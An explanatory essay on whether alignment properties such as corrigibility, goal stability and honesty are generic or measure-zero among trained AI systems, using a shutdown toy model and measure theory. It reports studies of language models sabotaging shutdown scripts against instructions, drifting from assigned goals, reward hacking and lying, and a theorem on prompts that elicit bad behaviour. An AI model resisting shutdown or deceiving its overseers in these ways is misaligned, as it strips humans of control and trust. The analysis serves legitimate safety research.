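# Whether desirable alignment properties are generic or measure-zero among trained systems

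## The question and the objects it concerns

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and they often study three properties: corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), stable goals and honesty. Such a property might be generic, meaning that nearly every system in some large collection has it, or measure-zero, meaning that a system drawn at random from the collection has it with probability zero. The difference matters because training is imprecise, ending somewhere near its target and usually somewhere else on a second run.

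Suppose a company trains a neural network to accept shutdown, and the network passes all the company's shutdown tests. If an engineer then changes the network slightly by training it a little more on an unrelated task, will it still accept shutdown? And if the company repeats the training run with the same data but different random starting weights, will the second network accept shutdown too?

There is no simple answer for existing models. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models and found that resistance to shutdown varied widely between models and depended a good deal on the wording of the instructions. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Some models interfered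 with the script in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, interprets the same results more mildly, attributing most of the stubborn resistance to a single model, Grok 4. He also reports that a Google DeepMind team eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. A model's compliance under one wording is therefore weak evidence that it would comply under another.

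These comparisons are between models with different designs and data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) instead repeated pretraining on the same data. They found that this changes which requests a model refuses, and that even reruns from the same random seed differ.

### A two-state example

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Take an assistant program with two *states*, or situations it can be in: Asked, where it is running and someone has requested shutdown, and Off. In Asked it has two *actions*. Comply moves it to Off, where it stays for good. Continue leaves it in Asked for another step, with the request still standing. (For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or word fragment.)

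A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The program's actions in Off don't matter, so a single number, the probability $p$ of choosing Comply in Asked, describes a policy here.

A *reward function* assigns numbers to states or actions. Let the rewards for Continue, Comply and Off be $r$, $c$ and 0. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the rule for moving between states, the starting state, the reward function and a discount rate. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses this standard definition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount rate, here 0.9, reduces a reward by a tenth for each step of delay.

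The *expected return* of a policy is the discounted sum of its rewards, averaged over chance. Call it $V$. The program either complies and collects $c$, or continues, collects $r$ and faces the same situation one step later, so $V = pc + (1-p)(r + 0.9V)$. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{pc + (1-p)r}{0.1 + 0.9p}.$$

An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return available. Always continuing returns $10r$, always complying returns $c$, and every mixture falls between the two. With $r=1$, the optimal policy complies at once if $c=12$ and never complies if $c=8$. If $c=10$, every policy is optimal.

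A neural network computes its policy from adjustable numbers called *parameters*, or weights. A large language model has billions of them, but this example needs only two, a score $w_1$ for Comply and a score $w_2$ for Continue. The softmax function turns the scores into the probability of Comply, $p = e^{w_1}/(e^{w_1}+e^{w_2})$. *Random initialisation* draws the starting weights from a probability distribution, often a bell curve centred on zero. The *training loss* measures how badly the network fits its training data. If every training example shows Comply as the right action, a common loss is $-\ln p$, which falls towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Here it raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$.

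### Corrigibility, stable goals and honesty as sets

For each of the three properties, the systems that have it form a subset of some space. The size of that subset depends heavily on the wording of the property's definition.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, require at least four things of a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
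2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least to report the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The two-state example can represent only one of the conditions for corrigibility, tolerating shutdown. If that condition must hold exactly, the only corrigible policy is $p=1$, while a tolerance of one per cent allows any $p$ from 0.99 to 1. The other conditions need more states, such as one in which the shutdown button is broken.

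Dropping conditions enlarges the set. Thorstad requires only that, in specified circumstances, an agent shut down on request and not try to prevent requests, while otherwise pursuing its goals competently. Other definitions change the space itself. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a variant called shutdown instructability. As restated in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), it also requires the human overseer to reliably choose shutdown when shutdown is better. The set then contains pairs of a system and an overseer, so the same network can belong to it with an attentive overseer but not with a careless one.

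Soares and colleagues also care about motive. They think it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, and they look for utility functions (in this setting, reward functions) that create no incentive to resist. A policy that complies only because someone has blocked every alternative is in the set of corrigible policies, but the reward function behind it may well lie outside the corresponding set of reward functions.

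Stable goals are goals that stay the same over time, across situations and under further learning or self-modification. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) measured stability over time in a simulated stock-trading task. Its drift score is 0 when the whole budget is in stocks that serve the assigned goal and 1 when it is all in stocks that work against it. Under adversarial messages, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at essentially zero for 30 steps. But when models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued the drift, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The set of low-drift policies was therefore large when the contexts included only adversarial messages, and noticeably smaller when they also included inherited histories.

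Failure across situations is called goal misgeneralisation, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as competent pursuit of unintended goals on inputs unlike the training data. Stability under further learning is harder to classify because it depends on how the system will learn as well as on its policy. Stability is also not always desirable. Menon and colleagues warn that agents more robust to drift may also lack corrigibility, because an agent that holds firmly to its goal may keep it even when its developers want to change it.

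For honesty, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. It takes a model's belief to be its consistent answer to neutral questions, and compares that with what the model states under pressure. Honesty in this sense is separate from accuracy, so a model with false beliefs can still be honest. An evasive answer does not count as a lie. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses a narrower definition of honesty, which also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It exempts performative assertions, such as a persuasive essay a user has requested.

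Under the benchmark's definition, honesty depends only on a model's answers, so the honest models form a subset of policies. A definition based on beliefs inferred from a network's internal activity would instead give a subset of parameter space, and two networks with identical outputs could then differ in honesty.

### Four spaces and the maps between them

People ask how common these properties are in four spaces: reward functions, policies, parameters, and the outcomes of training runs. The answers can differ completely. The table gives the share of each space that complies with shutdown in the two-state example, both exactly and with the one per cent tolerance. For reward functions, this is the share of draws whose optimal policy complies.

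| Space | How the draw works | Always complies ($p=1$) | Complies at least 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions | $r$ and $c$ from independent bell curves centred on zero | 50% | 50% |
| Reward functions | $r$ and $c$ uniformly between 0 and 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Policies | $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1 | 0% | 1% |
| Parameters | both weights from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 | 0% | 0.06% |
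| Parameters | both weights from a bell curve with standard deviation 10 | 0% | 37% |
| Training runs | long gradient descent, all examples show Comply | 0% | 100% |
| Training runs | the same, but 5% of examples show Continue | 0% | 0% |

The shares differ because the maps between the spaces are many-to-one and stretch some regions far more than others. For example, doubling both rewards, from $r=1$ and $c=12$ to 2 and 24, does not change the optimal policy. Neither does potential shaping, one of the transformations that Skalse and colleagues catalogue. It assigns each state a number, its potential, and adds to each reward 0.9 times the potential of the state the action leads to, minus the potential of the state it leaves. With a potential of 5 for Asked and 0 for Off, Continue now earns $1 + 4.5 - 5 = 0.5$ and Comply earns $12 + 0 - 5 = 7$. Always continuing then returns 5 and complying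 returns 7, so the advantage of complying is still 2. Half of the plane of reward functions thus leads to the policy $p=1$ and the other half to $p=0$. No reward function in the example has $p=0.7$ as its only optimal policy. The theorems about shutdown concern how this even split changes when staying on leaves an agent more options than switching off.

The map from parameters to policies is also many-to-one. Adding the same number to both weights does not change $p$, so the weights $(3, -2)$ and $(103, 98)$ give the same policy, which complies 99.3 per cent of the time. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this shift among many symmetries of real networks. Swapping two hidden units (the intermediate computing elements) together with their weights also leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of ten distinct units can be arranged in 3,628,800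 orders that all compute the same function.

Some functions are produced by more parameter settings than others, so counting functions and counting parameter settings can give different answers about how common a property is. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) studies the probability $P(f)$ that randomly drawn parameters produce a function $f$. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews evidence that this probability varies by orders of magnitude between functions and is much higher for simple ones. A property that is rare among all possible policies could therefore be common among randomly initialised networks if simple functions tend to have it, and the reverse could also happen.

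Training adds another map, from starting weights and data to final weights, and it does not sample uniformly from any set. In the example, gradient descent on clean data brings all starting weights above 99 per cent compliance, however rare such compliance was at initialisation. It never reaches $p=1$, because no finite weights produce that value. If one in twenty training examples shows Continue, every long run settles near $p=0.95$ and fails to meet the tolerance.

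That example has only one state to learn about, so all its runs agree. Real runs can differ wherever the training data do not determine behaviour. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports reinforcement-learning runs that differed only in their random seed and had similar training performance, yet succeeded on between 26 and 67 per cent of evaluation tasks. Safety scores also vary between runs, though the direction of an effect can be more consistent than its size. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), repeating the same fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) gave harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82, though some of that gap may come from randomness in generating the answers. Every fine-tuned model was more harmful than its base model.

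The same treatment can even have opposite effects in different runs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a treatment that reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, by 27.7 percentage points on average but increased it in about a fifth of runs. The runs covered five models with about five seeds each, so some unknown part of the variation comes from differences between models.

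### Thick sets and thin sets

A property that holds on a thick set survives small errors in the reward function. With $r=1$ and $c=12$, a developer who misjudges the reward for continuing can let it rise almost to 1.2 before the optimal policy stops complying. At $c=10$ complying and continuing tie, so the slightest error in $r$ makes one of them strictly better, and which one is a matter of chance. The reward functions that produce an exact tie form a line in the plane, and a line has no area, so if a safety property depends on a tie, ordinary training will not produce it by luck.

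A developer can handle a desirable property that holds only on a thin set in two ways. One is to hit the set exactly, by deriving the reward for complying from the other rewards instead of estimating it separately. The other is to enforce the property from outside the network, for instance with a program that cuts the power on request whatever the network outputs. In the two-state example, the second method gives perfect compliance with any weights. It is less dependable when the agent can disable the program, which is the case that worries Soares and colleagues.

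Thickness around one trained network is also separate from the success rate over repeated training. If training ends with $w_1 - w_2 = 6$, the network complies 99.75 per cent of the time, and the difference can shrink by 1.4 before compliance drops below 99 per cent. The slightly altered network in the opening case is then safe if the alteration reduced the difference by less than 1.4. The company cannot infer from this margin how often a fresh run would end in the same region. It can estimate the margin by perturbing and retesting the network it already has, but estimating the success rate requires more training runs.

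## What generic, open, dense and measure zero mean

A set of systems can be "thick" or "thin" in two senses. Topology, the mathematics of nearness, describes whether a small change can move a system into or out of the set. Measure theory, the mathematics of length, area and volume, describes how often a randomly drawn system falls in the set.

In the table below, a *ball* around a point contains every point within some fixed distance of it, so it is an interval on the line and a disc in the plane. A collection is *countable* if its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. The rational numbers (fractions) are countable and the real numbers are not.

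| Term | Definition | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Every member has a ball around it that lies wholly in the set | A disc without its rim |
| Dense | Every ball in the space, however small, contains a member | The rational numbers on the line |
| Nowhere dense | Every ball contains a smaller ball with no members | A circle drawn in the plane |
| Meagre | A countable union of nowhere dense sets | The rational numbers, as a list of single points |
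| Residual | The complement of a meagre set | The irrational numbers |
| Measure zero | For any positive number, however small, a sequence of intervals (or rectangles) with a smaller total length (or area) covers the set | A straight line in the plane |
| Full measure | The complement has measure zero | The plane without that line |
| Codimension $k$ | Near each member, $k$ independent equations pick out the set | In the plane, a line has codimension 1 and a point has codimension 2 |

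Density alone is too weak to mean "typical", since the rational and the irrational numbers are both dense. Mathematicians therefore call a property generic if it holds on an open dense set or, more weakly, on a residual set (one that contains the intersection of countably many open dense sets). The weaker definition works because of a theorem that René Baire published in 1899. In any complete space (roughly, one with no missing points, such as the line or the plane), countably many open dense sets have a dense intersection, so two generic properties can never exclude each other. Similarly, the intersection of countably many sets of full measure has full measure. *Measure and Category* (Oxtoby, 1971) develops this parallel at book length and shows where it breaks down.

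### Strict inequalities and equalities

The form of a condition usually determines which kind of set it defines. If $f$ is a continuous function and $a$ is a threshold, the strict inequality $f > a$ defines an open set, because a small enough move from any point where $f$ exceeds $a$ keeps $f$ above $a$. If $f$ exceeds $a$ by $\delta$ at some point and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then $f$ stays above $a$ at every point less than $\delta/L$ away.

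In the two-state example, the optimal policy complies with shutdown when $c - 10r > 0$. At $r=1$ and $c=12$, the value of $c - 10r$ is 2. Moving the point $(r,c)$ by a distance $d$ changes this value by at most $\sqrt{101}\,d$, about $10.05d$, so the optimal policy still complies after any error that moves the point by less than 0.199.

An equality $f = a$ usually defines a set of codimension one and measure zero. It does so whenever $f$ has continuous derivatives and its gradient, the list of its slopes along each coordinate, is not zero at any solution. The implicit function theorem then makes one coordinate a smooth function of the others near each solution, so the solutions form a curve in the plane or a surface in three-dimensional space. The gradient of $c-10r$ is $(-10, 1)$ everywhere, so the reward functions that produce a tie form a set of codimension one and measure zero.

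Some equalities fail the test and still define thin sets. The function $(c-10r)^2$ is zero on the same line as before, and its gradient is also zero there. But the rule can fail without the condition. The function $\max(0, r)$, called the ReLU and common in neural networks, is zero on the entire half-plane where $r \le 0$. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on some input because its total input is negative, it still outputs zero after any sufficiently small change to the weights. The equality "this unit outputs exactly zero" therefore holds on a thick set.

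The gradient doesn't need to be checked for *real-analytic* functions, which equal their own Taylor series near every point. Polynomials, exponentials and the softmax function are examples. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof that, on a connected domain (one that is all in one piece), the solutions of $f=0$ have measure zero unless $f$ is zero everywhere. At any solution, some derivative of $f$ must be nonzero, because otherwise $f$ would be zero throughout the domain. If $k$ is the lowest order at which a derivative is nonzero, then some derivative of order $k-1$ (possibly $f$ itself) is zero at that point but has a nonzero gradient there. The point therefore lies in the part of that derivative's zero set where the gradient is nonzero, and this part has measure zero. Since $f$ has only countably many derivatives, countably many such sets cover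 all the solutions, and their union also has measure zero.

Each further independent equation adds one to the codimension. A random draw from a distribution with a density has zero probability of satisfying the equations exactly, whether there is one equation or several. The number of equations matters a great deal, however, if the definition allows a tolerance. Stinchcombe (2002), in *Some Genericity Analyses in Nonparametric Statistics*, notes that the points of the unit ball within $\varepsilon$ of a flat set of codimension $k$ make up a share of the order of $\varepsilon^k$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one equation leaves roughly a hundredth of the ball and five equations leave roughly a ten-billionth. The set of points within the tolerance has positive volume, but it may still be far too small for random search to find.

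Infinitely many strict inequalities may also fail to define an open set. The conditions $-1/n < x < 1/n$, for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, each define an open interval, but only $x=0$ satisfies them all. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts, so strict thresholds on all of them still define an open set, although the worst prompt limits the safe radius.

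### An example from transformers

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) applied the rule on equalities to transformers, the network design behind most language models. They asked whether two different prompts can produce exactly the same internal state at the last token, which they call a collision.

If the network uses smooth activation functions, this internal state is a real-analytic function of the weights, and so is the squared distance between the states for two prompts. A collision occurs when this distance is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the two prompts, for example by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first place where they differ. Because the squared distance is real-analytic and nonzero for some weights, the weights that produce a collision have measure zero. There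 are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that produce a collision for any pair also have measure zero, and random initialisation from any distribution with a density avoids them with probability one.

After any fixed number of training steps, the probability that the weights lie in the bad set, where collisions occur, is still zero. A step of gradient descent replaces the weights $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. This map is also real-analytic, and the factor by which it stretches volume is nonzero outside a set of measure zero. A step therefore cannot flatten a region of positive volume onto a set of measure zero. Billions of comparisons in six language models produced no collisions.

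von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proved a sharper dichotomy for each layer of the network. Either some pair of prompts collides at every setting of the weights, or the settings without collisions form an open dense set. The proof leaves out ReLU networks, and the guarantee about training also excludes clipped gradients and low-precision updates. In his experiments on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models he saw no collisions at full precision or with internal activations rounded to 8 bits. With activations rounded to 4 bits he found a modest number. A rounding function is flat between its jumps, which is exactly where the condition on the gradient fails.

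The same argument applies when a developer wants an equality to hold. If a safety property amounts to an exact real-analytic equation in the weights, and some settings violate that equation, then under the theorem's assumptions a finite training run from a random start misses the property with probability one. The run may still come extremely close. Suppose the two-weight network trains on equal numbers of Comply and Continue examples, with a step size of 0.1. The difference $w_1 - w_2$ then shrinks by about 5 per cent per step. If it starts at 1, it is below 0.0001 after 200 steps. The network soon meets any realistic tolerance for a tie, but the difference is not exactly zero at any step.

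### Generic but improbable

A property can hold on an open dense set and still be very unlikely. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1, choose a small number $e$, and put an open interval of length $e/2^k$ around the $k$-th number on the list. The union of these intervals is open, and it is dense because it contains every rational number. Its total length is at most

$$\frac{e}{2} + \frac{e}{4} + \frac{e}{8} + \dots = e.$$

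With $e = 0.01$, the complement of this open dense set has length at least 0.99, so a uniform draw from the unit interval lands outside the set at least 99 per cent of the time. The complement still contains no interval, because every interval contains a rational number.

An arbitrarily small push can move any point out of that complement if its direction and size are chosen deliberately. But by Lebesgue's density theorem, for almost every point of the complement, the share of a surrounding ball that the complement fills tends to 1 as the ball shrinks. A sufficiently small random push from such a point therefore nearly always leaves it in the complement. The complement's lack of an interior matters for the worst possible change, but it is weak evidence about a typical one.

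Sets like the intervals around the rationals also arise in ordinary models of motion. *Prevalence* (Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, 1992) cites an example that Vladimir Arnold studied, in which a point jumps around a circle by the rule $x \mapsto x + \omega + \varepsilon \sin x$. For any fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the values of $\omega$ that give a stable repeating cycle form an open dense set, so a stable cycle is generic. But the total length of that set shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so when $\varepsilon$ is small, a randomly chosen $\omega$ is unlikely to give one.

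A residual set can even have measure zero. An irrational number is a *Liouville number* if, for every positive integer $n$, there is a fraction $p/q$, with $q > 1$, less than $1/q^n$ away. One example is 0.110001000…, with a 1 in decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on. For each $n$, the open intervals of radius $1/q^n$ around all such fractions together form an open dense set. The Liouville numbers are the irrational numbers that lie in all of these sets, so they form a residual set. But the intervals shrink quickly as $q$ grows. Oxtoby shows that, for any $n$ above 2, the intervals needed to cover the Liouville numbers between $-1$ and 1 have a total length of at most $5/(n-2)$. This bound tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the Liouville numbers have measure zero.

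Being a Liouville number is therefore generic in the topological sense, while not being one is generic in the measure sense. Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, includes a proof of this, and its documentation page *Volume of the set of Liouville numbers* notes that two mutually exclusive properties can both be generic. A claim that an alignment property is generic is incomplete unless its author specifies which sense is meant.

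The conflict cannot arise for a property defined by finitely many real-analytic equations and inequalities. Outside the zero sets of the functions involved, their signs are locally constant, so each point has a ball around it on which the property either always holds or always fails. If such a property is dense, its exceptions all lie in those zero sets and have measure zero. The conflict can arise when a definition uses infinitely many conditions or functions that are not analytic.

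### Spaces with infinitely many dimensions

A neural network has finitely many weights, so ordinary volume makes sense in its parameter space. Some policies and reward functions, such as a policy that responds to a continuous sensor reading, need infinitely many numbers to describe them. A space of such functions has no usable notion of volume.

Shifting a set doesn't change its ordinary volume, called Lebesgue measure. Suppose a measure on an infinite-dimensional space had this property and gave some ball of radius $\varepsilon$ finite volume. That ball contains infinitely many smaller balls of radius $\varepsilon/4$, each centred a distance $\varepsilon/2$ from its centre along a different coordinate axis. The smaller balls don't overlap, and they all have the same volume because they are shifted copies of one another. Their total volume is finite, so each must have volume zero. In the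 separable spaces that analysts mostly use, countably many such balls cover the whole space, so it would have volume zero too. Otherwise, every ball must have infinite volume.

Hunt and colleagues defined a version of "measure zero" that doesn't require a volume on the whole space. They call a set S *shy* if some probability distribution confined to a compact set (in finite dimensions, one that is closed and bounded) gives probability zero to S and to every shifted copy of S. This definition applies to Borel sets, which include all open and closed sets, and any subset of a shy set also counts as shy. The complement of a shy set is *prevalent*. In finite dimensions, a set is shy exactly when it has measure zero. Countable unions of shy sets are shy, and prevalent sets are dense. The survey *Haar null and Haar meager sets* (2016) traces the idea to Jens Christensen, who introduced it in 1972.

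A single line through the space is often enough for the test. For example, the functions on the unit interval whose average is exactly zero form a shy set. Adding a constant $\lambda$ to any function raises its average by $\lambda$, so exactly one value of $\lambda$ makes the average zero, and a random $\lambda$ from a bounded interval has probability zero of hitting that value. The same reasoning applies to ties between two courses of action. If raising one reward steadily changes the difference between their expected returns, at most one value of that reward produces a tie, whatever the other rewards are.

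A prevalent property can still have probability zero, however. Stinchcombe explains that any probability distribution on one of these spaces puts all its weight on a countable union of compact sets. Compact sets are shy in infinite dimensions, so for every distribution there is a shy set that contains a random draw with probability one. The functions that a neural network of fixed size can compute on a bounded range of inputs also form a countable union of compact sets, because the network's weights range over a countable union of closed balls and its outputs depend continuously on them. So a theorem that almost every continuous function has some property may apply to none of the functions the network can compute.

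### Changing the space, the distance or the measure

Stinchcombe gives an example in which the answer depends on the choice of space. Suppose a statistical method works only when a population's mean equals its standard deviation. Among all pairs of positive numbers, the pairs that meet this condition lie on a diagonal line with no area, so the method almost never works. If the statistician already knows that the population is on that line, the method always works. A developer who sets the reward for complying by the formula $c = 10r$ restricts the space in the same way, since every reward function in the resulting one-dimensional space produces a tie.

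Rounding also changes the space. If the two weights of the example network are drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, they are equal with probability zero, but they are equal about 27 per cent of the time once the computer rounds each to the nearest whole number.

The choice of distance determines which changes count as small. Oxtoby compares two distances between functions, the largest gap between their graphs and the area between them. A very narrow spike of height 1 is far from the zero function under the first distance and close to it under the second. The same choice matters for a policy that responds to a sensor reading between 0 and 1 and must keep its probability of a dangerous action below 1 per cent at every reading. If the distance between policies is the largest difference at any reading, a policy that stays below half a per cent everywhere has a safety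 margin. If the distance is the average difference, no policy has a safety margin, because taking the dangerous action with certainty on a tiny range of readings barely changes the average. Theorems about how rare safe policies are, including a disputed one, depend on choices of this kind.

Changing the measure often doesn't affect which sets have probability zero. Any two distributions with densities that are positive everywhere have the same measure-zero sets, and a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse preserves these sets too. But two such distributions can assign very different probabilities to other sets, as the two bell curves for the two-weight network did for high compliance. Arguments about which goals an AI system is likely to have face the same difficulty, since they need a measure over goals.

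A rougher change of coordinates can even affect whether a set has measure zero. The open dense set of intervals around the rationals has total length at most 0.01. We can relabel each point $x$ of the unit interval with the fraction of that length lying to the left of $x$. The new labels still run continuously from 0 to 1 and keep the points in order, so open sets stay open and dense sets stay dense. But the intervals now have total length 1, and their complement, which filled at least 99 per cent of the unit interval, has length zero. Oxtoby proves that for any meagre subset of the unit interval, some continuous relabelling of this kind gives it measure zero.

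### Neither generic nor measure-zero

Many properties are neither generic nor measure-zero. In the two-state example, the half-plane of reward functions that favour compliance is open and has infinite area, but it is not dense, because every reward function within 0.199 of the one with $r=1$ and $c=8$ favours continuing. Compliance and non-compliance are both robust in this example. Hunt and colleagues discuss comparable sets in infinite-dimensional spaces. If such a space is separable, its open sets are never shy, but they need not be prevalent.

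A set can have positive volume and still lack this robustness. Oxtoby constructs a set of real numbers such that both the set and its complement have positive length in every interval. A random draw may well land in such a set, but numbers outside the set lie arbitrarily close to every member. No member therefore has a safe margin, which requires a ball around it that lies wholly inside the set.

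Definitions with a tolerance usually provide such a ball. Suppose a property requires a continuous score to exceed a threshold, as in "complies more than 99 per cent of the time", and that some systems pass while others score strictly below the threshold. Both groups form non-empty open sets, so in parameter space both have positive volume and neither is dense. The property is therefore neither generic nor measure-zero. The chance that training produces it depends on the sizes of the two regions under the relevant distribution and on which of them training tends to reach.

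## Honesty and safety: never versus almost never

A developer can require that a model never lie, or that it lie less than once in ten thousand statements. Among models that sample their answers, those that meet the first requirement form a set of measure zero, while those that meet the second form an open set.

### Sampling an answer or taking the likeliest one

Suppose a model can respond to a question by stating what it believes, declining to answer or lying. A policy assigns these responses probabilities that add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle with one response at each corner. The policies that never lie make up the side opposite the lying corner, and that side has no area. The policies that lie with probability below $e$ form a strip along that side. The strip is open within the triangle and covers a fraction $1-(1-e)^2$ of its area, about 2 per cent for $e=0.01$.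 With more possible responses, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex, and the side becomes one of its faces, which has no volume.

A model with a softmax output gives every response with a finite score a positive probability, so it can't reach that face, just as no finite weights produced $p=1$ in the two-state example. If any available response would be a lie, no finite setting of the weights satisfies "never lies". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) makes the same point about false statements in general. The probability of a lie can still be tiny. If the honest response scores 20 higher than the lie, the lie is about two billionths as likely.

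This result can fail in deployed systems because of two ordinary features. In 32-bit arithmetic, a response that scores more than about 104 below the top response gets a probability of exactly zero, because the computer rounds it down. Many systems also discard unlikely words before sampling. Either feature can reduce the probability of a lie to zero across a whole region of weight settings.

A model that always gives its highest-scoring response never lies on a given question if an honest response scores strictly higher than every lie. For a finite set of questions, this condition is a finite list of strict inequalities, so the models that never lie on those questions form an open set in parameter space. If the smallest lead on any question is 0.5, and no lead changes by more than 10 per unit of distance in parameter space, every model within a distance of 0.05 is also honest on those questions.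 Long answers only add more inequalities, one group for each word.

Honesty also depends on what the model believes, and beliefs could shift with the weights. But if the developer defines the model's beliefs as its most likely answers to neutral questions, a small change in the weights won't change them unless two answers tie. The same network can therefore satisfy "never lies" with a margin under one way of choosing responses and fail it under another.

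### What a tolerance costs

A small tolerance adds up over many statements. If a model lies with probability 0.0001 each time, the chance of at least one lie in ten thousand independent statements is

$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

To bring the chance of at least one lie in a run of ten thousand down to 1 per cent, the developer needs a lie rate of about one in a million. At a rate of one in ten thousand, the expected number of lies per run is one. If the lies come in clusters, more runs will contain none, but the expected number stays the same.

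An average can also hide a reliable failure. A model that always lies on one prompt in ten thousand, and never on the others, has the same average rate as a model that lies at random once in ten thousand responses. But anyone who finds one of the first model's failing prompts can get a lie every time.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proved an early theorem about drawing out rare behaviour. It writes the model's distribution over text as a mixture, $\alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$, of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$. It assumes that $P_-$ behaves badly after every prompt, and that text from $P_-$ keeps providing evidence, sentence by sentence, of which component produced it. Then for any $\alpha > 0$, however small, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as $P_-$.

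By Bayes' rule, each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds in that component's favour, so its share of the mixture eventually approaches 1. The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so cutting $\alpha$ a thousandfold adds a fixed number of sentences. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could protect a sufficiently well-aligned model.

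This theorem requires more than a positive probability of lying. A model that lies at random in one sentence out of ten thousand, whatever came before, has no component that lies persistently, and no prompt can raise its rate of lying. Whether real models resemble the mixture is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components of a real model, so they used a version of Llama 2 trained to behave badly as a stand-in for $P_-$. The original chat model drifted towards the stand-in's behaviour roughly as the theory predicts.

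### Errors that are not lies

Language models also make false statements that they do not internally represent as false. These are errors rather than lies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining produces such errors even when the training text contains no mistakes.

Their argument turns a text generator into a classifier. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. A model that sorts statements badly in this way must also generate errors:

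$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

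The bound is substantial for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from a pattern. Suppose there are 100 million training examples, 20 per cent of them state a birthday that appears only once, and each birthday has 364 wrong alternatives. The theorem then implies that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the error rate is at least 18 per cent minus $\delta$.

Error-free models are still possible. A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, and neither does one that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and declines all others. The bound allows this because such models are badly calibrated as models of text. Further training could move a model in that direction, but Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score. They propose stating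 a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 per cent confident.

Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Under the MASK benchmark's definition, these are not lies, because the model has no consistent belief to contradict. A broader definition of honesty could still count them as dishonest, because giving a specific date implies knowledge the model lacks.

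Models' statements about themselves raise the same issue. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models describe their own behaviour very consistently, but the descriptions fit other models about as well as the models they are meant to describe. Removing the pressure to withhold an answer did not restore self-knowledge, so the false descriptions look more like ignorance than concealment.

The gap between "never" and "almost never" is widest when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, treat a language model as any computable function from strings to strings. There are only countably many such functions, so we can list them all and define the only correct answer to the $n$-th input as one that none of the first $n$ models gives. Every model then errs on infinitely many inputs.

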